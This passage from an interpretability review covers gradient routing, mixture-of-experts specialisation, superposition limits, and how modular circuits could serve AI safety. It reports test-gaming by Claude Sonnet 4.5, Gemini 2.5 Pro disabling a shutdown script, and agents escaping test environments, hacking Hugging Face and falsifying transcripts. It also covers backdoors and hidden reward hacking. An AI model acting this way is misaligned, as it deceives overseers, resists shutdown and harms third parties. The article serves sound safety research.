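Researchers can also specify the separation themselves. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the whole network process every text, but control which parts learn from it. During the backward pass, they compute

gradient at v = Σᵤ α_(v→u) × (gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

where u runs over the parts that read directly from v. With every α equal to 1, this is ordinary training. Setting α to 0 blocks the gradient. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.8 on a text about viruses and would normally receive a gradient of −0.2. It still adds its 0.8 to the computation, but its gradient becomes 0, so this text doesn't change the weights that feed into it.

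In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry also included some they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", an effect they call absorption. Once a region has learned something useful for related text, it reduces the prediction error on that text, so other parts of the model are under less pressure to learn the same thing.

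Their largest language model had 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens about viruses and biology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then removed those neurons. The table shows the resulting rise in loss, in nats. The last column shows the rise after they briefly trained the model further on web text and then on two examples of the biology text.

| Text | Just after removal | After further training |
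|---|---|---|
| Biology relevant to weapons | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| The same, excluding the 20 tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Removing these neurons did lasting damage mostly to the model's performance on biology, as intended. But at first it harmed performance on general text even more, so the rest of the model had come to depend on these neurons, and they were not yet a module by the standard of independence.

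Later methods train the model to work without the reserved region. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve some attention heads and neurons for a target subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject updates only the reserved weights. On text labelled as ordinary, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the model has to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights. Shilov and colleagues block the gradients of the weights themselves, because the weights that read from a neuron can still change when only the neuron's gradient is blocked.

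This method removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, but made training about 6% less efficient on general knowledge. Undoing the removal took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, compared with 13 million for a method that suppresses knowledge after training. In smaller models, with 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the target knowledge leaked into the other weights as model size increased.

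Roland and colleagues trained the largest such models, with up to 5 billion parameters. Next to each layer's main MLP, they put a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the main MLP, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a subject always trains its module and sometimes the shared weights too. On some general text, a random module is switched on, so that the main MLP learns to work with or without it.

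Performance here is the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, performance was 0.95 on story topics whose modules were on and 0.94 on other stories. On one topic whose module was off, it was 0.61, close to the 0.65 of a model trained without that topic. With up to 20 topics, performance on the remaining stories was about 0.88, so the separation noticeably reduces performance.

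In the 800-million-parameter model, switching on all four modules together worked as well as switching on one, although training had never used that combination. This is some evidence that the modules are independent. But keeping the data apart may matter more than this design. When all the text had correct labels, training a small low-rank addition to a general model for each subject worked about as well, as long as only one addition was used at a time.

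Routing had a clearer advantage when half of the text had no label. With routing, performance on the removed subjects fell to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both the low-rank additions and data filtering. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly. They also ran only one model at each of the two largest sizes, 2 and 5 billion parameters.

These modules are only partly what interpretability researchers want. Their developers chose the subjects in advance, and knowing that a module learned from virology papers doesn't explain how it works. Most of the computation still happens in an ordinary dense network, where nothing in training encourages separate circuits for grammar and arithmetic.

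### Letting a router choose

A mixture-of-experts model also divides its MLPs, but its router learns without labels which experts should process each token. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by the router. Developers use this design because it gives much of the performance of a large model with the compute needed to run a smaller one. It is the only pressure discussed here that is already common in large language models, and it doesn't sacrifice performance for modularity.

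Researchers disagree about what the experts specialise in. Some studies find that they specialise in broad topics such as biology or code, and others find that they mainly respond to particular tokens or to syntax. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue instead that experts do narrow tasks. For example, one expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes abbreviations from role-playing games.

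Researchers had a language model describe hundreds of experts in three models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. A second language model used each description to distinguish texts that activated the expert from texts that activated other experts in the same layer. Most descriptions had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.8. The researchers also wrote new prompts for 30 experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On prompts written for other experts, the router didn't select it about 80% of the time. This supports the descriptions, but the test only measured contributions and didn't remove an expert to see whether the behaviour failed.

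To test whether experts specialise in broad topics or narrow tasks, Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert differed from its layer's average. In late layers, the words that experts promoted looked much more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10. If the small clusters fit inside the larger ones, a finer grouping can't lower this score, so only the size of the increase is informative. An expert that promoted all biology words equally would score about the same either way, so the large increase suggests that experts aren't purely topical.

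Their comparison with dense models is harder to interpret. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, single neurons in experts identified a concept better than single neurons in dense models, especially when the router selected a smaller share of the experts. But the test used the best expert in any layer, which gives a model with many experts more chances to produce a good match. The test also included only tokens that the router had sent to an expert, and part of the advantage may come from the router's sorting of tokens, as inneratom-ai found for neuron selectivity.

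The amount of specialisation also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares how strongly routers use each expert for Hebrew and English. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts were used measurably more for one language, compared with only about a quarter in a Nemotron model. Experts are therefore somewhat specialised, but a router alone doesn't reliably give each function its own expert.

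### Why sharing is useful

Some functions are useful almost everywhere. In one experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a network that learned to compress images of the digits 0 to 4 could also represent 5 to 9 well, without having seen them. Keeping the representations of the two sets separate required training that specifically prevented sharing. Similarly, general knowledge of English helps with every story topic, which probably explains the figure of 0.61 for a topic with its module switched off.

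Functions that share neurons also need fewer of them in total. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a toy network that has to compute 100 functions with fewer than 100 neurons. When trained to minimise the squared error, it learned half of the functions perfectly and did not learn the others. When trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, it shared neurons between functions and learned all 100 about equally well.

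Limited capacity doesn't always lead a network to share it among functions, because the best allocation depends on the loss. Suppose a network can either make no error on half of the functions and an error of 1 on the others, or make an error of 0.8 on all of them. The first option has the lower average squared error (0.5 versus 0.64), but the second has the lower average fourth power of the error (0.41 versus 0.5). *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a continuing dispute about which small trained networks compute in superposition.

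The theory of computation in superposition is about how much a network could gain by sharing neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a network that receives m yes-or-no features and has to detect every pair that is present together. One neuron can detect one pair by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both features are present. Doing this for every pair takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons.

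If few features are present at once, the network needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and becomes active if at least two of them are present. The average activation of all the neurons that read both features in a pair indicates whether both are present. Other features sometimes activate some of these neurons, but seldom most of them, so the average is nearly correct. This takes about m^(2/3) neurons for m features, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 times as many features, there are about a million times as many pairs, but the network needs only about 100 times as many neurons.

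Hänni and colleagues also proved that wide enough networks with random weights very probably make all these pairs readable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that a small network trained on this task learned a dense solution much like a random one. In such a network, each neuron helps detect many pairs and each pair depends on many neurons, so removing a neuron slightly damages many functions.

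Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a limit to this saving. A network with n neurons can compute far more than n functions, but at most about n²/log n. With 1,000 neurons, that is on the order of 100,000 functions, ignoring constant factors. The limit applies to networks whose weights determine which of many possible sets of functions they compute. It doesn't apply to detecting every pair, because there is only one possible set of functions in that case.

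The basic argument relies on counting the possible tasks. Suppose a network has to rearrange 1,000 inputs into any order we choose. There are 1,000! orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8,530. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights, so if each weight holds one bit, n must be at least 93. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that sometimes make mistakes. They also construct networks that come close to the limit when only a few inputs are active at once.

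This limit is far below the exponential number of concepts a model can represent in superposition, so we can infer little from that number about how many concepts the model can compute with.

These results show that giving every function its own neurons can require far more neurons than sharing them, but they don't rule out other kinds of modules. One of Adler and Shavit's constructions gives each output its own channel, spread over neurons that it shares with other channels. They report that later work found the same technique in small trained networks. A method that looks for whole neurons would miss such a module, but one that splits the weights might find it.

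*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that nobody has measured how much of a trained model's superposition comes from having too few neurons and how much from incidental effects of training. If too few neurons is the main cause, wider models should separate more of their functions without any extra training pressure, but if the causes are mostly incidental, extra width alone may not help. The survey also found no method that reduces superposition without reducing a model's capability.

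## Whether modular circuits are worth pursuing for safety

Keeping functions apart usually lowers performance or requires extra neurons, and looking for separate parts in ordinary models takes a lot of work. Many researchers accept these drawbacks because they hope the results will make AI safer. Sharkey and colleagues list several aims, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous thinking, changing their internal mechanisms and predicting how they will act in unseen situations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), find out what dangerous knowledge a model has, and set bounds on the errors it could make.

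The safety case for modular circuits is that separable parts would let researchers find a dangerous mechanism, predict what it will do on new inputs, edit it without side effects, and establish that the model has no others like it. These four tasks require very different amounts of modularity.

### Finding a mechanism and predicting what it does

To detect danger, a researcher only needs a signal that can be read from the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, that detect when a model is cheating to get a high score. The probes don't require the cheating to have its own circuit.

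*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into text without a list of things to look for. The researchers trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

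Predicting a model's behaviour takes more than a readable signal, but it doesn't always require a fully modular model. Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict two of the model's mistakes, although the circuit's channels had hundreds of connections to the rest of the model. This worked because the other parts mattered little on the inputs they chose. To predict behaviour on any input, a researcher would have to know when, if ever, the other parts will interfere.

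Good descriptions of individual neurons don't solve this problem. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and each description predicts its neuron's activity correctly 95% of the time, as in the easier test by Tigges and colleagues. If the errors are independent, all 20 predictions would be right only about 36% of the time. The model might behave the same way with a few neurons wrong, but telling which errors matter requires knowing how the neurons work together.

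### Editing a mechanism and ruling out others

An edit can avoid side effects only if the edited part is independent of the model's other functions, though the rest of the model need not be modular. Editing weights by hand has worked in favourable cases, but Shone and Dunlap found that facts are usually spread over many neurons. Each of those neurons may also have other uses.

Researchers more often change a model by steering, which means adding a vector to its activations. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered for a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered for one task alone but for an unrelated task when added together. If a direction belonged to one module, making the vector longer should strengthen its effect, not change the task. Hewitt trained the vectors to have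 these effects, so the results don't show that most directions behave this way. But they show that testing an edit at one strength, or by itself, can't establish what it will do at another strength or when combined with other edits.

Steering can also fail when researchers already have a plausible direction. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from six questions that Anthropic had previously used to detect backdoored behaviour worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but in practice a user wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

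Ruling out a dangerous mechanism is the hardest of the four tasks. Nanda, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism. If a search that would detect such a mechanism half the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to 5.3%. If the search would detect it 99% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.1%, but researchers seldom know how much their search would have missed.

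In a fully modular model, researchers could check every module and measure the connections between them. But the mechanism they are looking for could be in any part of the model left unexplained, such as a transcoder's error terms or a spare copy that parameter decomposition has missed.

Even if every module in a model is harmless on its own, showing that the model is safe requires knowing how the modules combine. For example, one module might predict what a reader believes and another might write persuasive text. Both have ordinary uses, but together they could support deception.

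Full modularity matters most for ruling out danger. For editing, it matters that at least the edited part is independent of the rest of the model. The evidence that current methods can do either in a large model is weak. Finding problems needs the least modularity and has had more practical success.

### Neurons as safety tools

In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested how useful readable neurons are for safety in a model not divided into modules. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions and the words their outputs promote. The neurons needed no extra training or labelled examples, unlike probes, sparse autoencoders and most steering vectors.

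The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful for detecting a new kind of harm that nobody has labelled examples of yet.

The neurons did better at steering, where adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This shows that the vector has a useful effect, but the neuron may also do other things.

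Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to find behaviours that finetuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) had hidden in a model. They compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They studied models deliberately trained to have backdoors, as well as models with emergent misalignment or subliminal learning. In emergent misalignment, narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. The researchers found neurons behind the trained behaviours and used the comparison to build auditing methods that work from the weights.

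They also report that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. This helps an auditor, because descriptions written for the original model may still apply. But removing a few neurons to delete the new behaviour would probably also remove the old functions those neurons still serve.

Unlearning, which means training a model to forget hazardous knowledge, is a more worrying case. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP-cyber, a set of questions about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the methods whose effects generalised appeared to work through something like a backdoor. A developer who looked only at the lower test scores might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. Interpretability helped reveal this problem, which is easier than proving that no hazardous knowledge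 remains.

### Whether a large model has a short explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), argue that complex systems are hard to describe briefly. If so, there may be no explanation of a language model that is both complete enough to guarantee safety and short enough for a person to understand.

The size of current models makes this a serious objection. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Describing each one in 20 words would take about 27 million words, or roughly 270 long books, without covering any interactions between neurons.

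This calculation doesn't rule out a shorter explanation, because a regular rule or a division into modules could make the description much shorter. The objection is therefore weaker if large models are nearly decomposable, but nobody has yet shown that they are. It is also much weaker against probes, which can detect cheating whether or not anyone can explain the whole model.

Some researchers hope that AI agents will read explanations that are too long for people. Cammarata wants to study a network's neurons and circuits directly, with experiments "at agentic scale", and Tigges and colleagues already use agents to write descriptions of neurons. Agents would help with the volume of work, but a person would still have to judge whether their conclusions were right. If the purpose is to find out whether AI systems can be trusted, an agent's summary would not fully answer the question, because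 the agent is also an AI system.

### Google DeepMind's turn to smaller goals

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In September 2025, Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by calling the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team now works directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress with experiments.

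Nanda and colleagues' reasons come partly from their own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they studied for much of 2024. They write that they improved measures such as reconstruction error without knowing what a given improvement meant. They had expected classifiers built from SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data because the features were interpretable, but the classifiers mostly did not. Results on unlearning were also poor. SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

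The team also thinks the field's successes have come from very incomplete understanding. Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The intervention only partly removed the problem, but it revealed misbehaviour that the tests had missed. The researchers didn't need a circuit to do this, and SAEs did no better than ordinary steering.

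Sometimes the researchers didn't need to look inside a model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down while it was solving mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They therefore recommend trying prompts, probes and steering before more complicated methods.

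A third reason is that newer models are harder to study with existing tools. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that Nanda and colleagues wrote that most techniques work poorly on large models acting in complex environments over long chains of reasoning. They also believe that human-level AI may arrive fairly soon, which would leave less time for research that might take a decade to produce results.

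Some researchers now ask for a stronger justification before studying toy models or tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, because the findings may not carry over to leading models. Work on modular circuits is harder to justify by this standard, because much of the best evidence for them comes from small models, such as the weight-sparse Python model and the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

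Nanda and colleagues haven't entirely rejected the older aim of ambitious reverse engineering. They write that it is not useless and need not stop, and that part of the field should do curiosity-driven research. They still consider SAEs useful for exploration and would welcome a complicated new method if it worked on a task that matters. But they have changed how they divide their effort and what they count as progress.

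### Anthropic's turn to monitoring and investigation

Anthropic changed direction later, for somewhat different reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically focused on fully understanding models by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, but over the past year had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

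One reason to pursue modular circuits is that models may increasingly think without writing out their thoughts. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, a model's text will reveal less about what it is doing. Anthropic therefore wants better ways to monitor activations.

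Another reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved in ways that need investigation. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. To find the cause, investigators need to know the model's reasoning when it acted and what in its situation influenced it.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why written records may not be enough. AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. As Henry points out, the published reports don't mention any examination of the model's activations, and METR couldn't run the model itself. A probe might have added evidence free of the agents'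 edits, though nobody knows whether it would have worked in this case.

Anthropic continues a reduced version of the older programme. Its interpretability team still does basic science on how models think and how training generalises, and it now studies models at several levels of abstraction. Lindsey explains the change mostly by the urgency of other work, not by a finding that models can't be decomposed. The change is therefore weaker evidence against modular circuits than DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs. Still, one of the largest groups pursuing a complete explanation no longer makes that its main goal.

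### Why some researchers continue

Reverse engineering still had more researchers than the pragmatic approach in 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers on pragmatic interpretability. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* page estimates 100 to 200 for reverse engineering and lists Bushnaq, Braun, Sharkey, Olah and Gao, among others.

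The best argument for continuing is that a model may use concepts nobody has thought to test for. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, where researchers start with a model's parts and work out what they do, from methods where researchers start with a human concept and look for it in the model. Their example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo a fixed number. The model used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers understood this only afterwards, and a probe for carrying would not have revealed it.

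The same could be true of a dangerous mechanism. A probe for lying needs examples of lying, and it may miss a strategy that resembles none of them. SAEs and natural language autoencoders can find some unexpected things without labels, so full reverse engineering isn't the only alternative to probes. But ruling out a mechanism would require accounting for everything a model computes, and neither method does that.

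Critics also think the pragmatic approach judges interpretability in the wrong way. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that comparing every method with simpler tools favours whatever improves a score, even if it produces no understanding. The post applies this criticism to natural language autoencoders, because a reader can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may include thoughts the model never had. This is a good reason not to treat a description as proof, but the method can still suggest where to look, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings in other ways.

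A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them, so asking for a practical payoff within ten years could discourage important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true, but reply that researchers already tend to prefer curiosity-driven work, so the next person to choose a project should probably lean towards practical problems. Even if that is good advice for the field as a whole, it may not be a reason for everyone to stop looking for modules.

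Cammarata is more optimistic about what further work would require. If neurons are already readable, researchers can reverse engineer a model without a second network, though the number of interactions would still be a problem.

Researchers could test whether separable parts help with safety without first explaining a whole model. Vigouroux and Sharkey have recovered the weights that matter for a chosen kind of text, such as CSS. Researchers could apply the same method to a hazardous subject, remove the parts it finds, and compare the result with ordinary unlearning. They would need to check written answers as well as multiple-choice scores, look for other copies of the knowledge, and measure how much further training restores it. An edit that lasted longer and did less damage than simpler methods would show the kind of practical advantage that Nanda and colleagues want from complicated methods.
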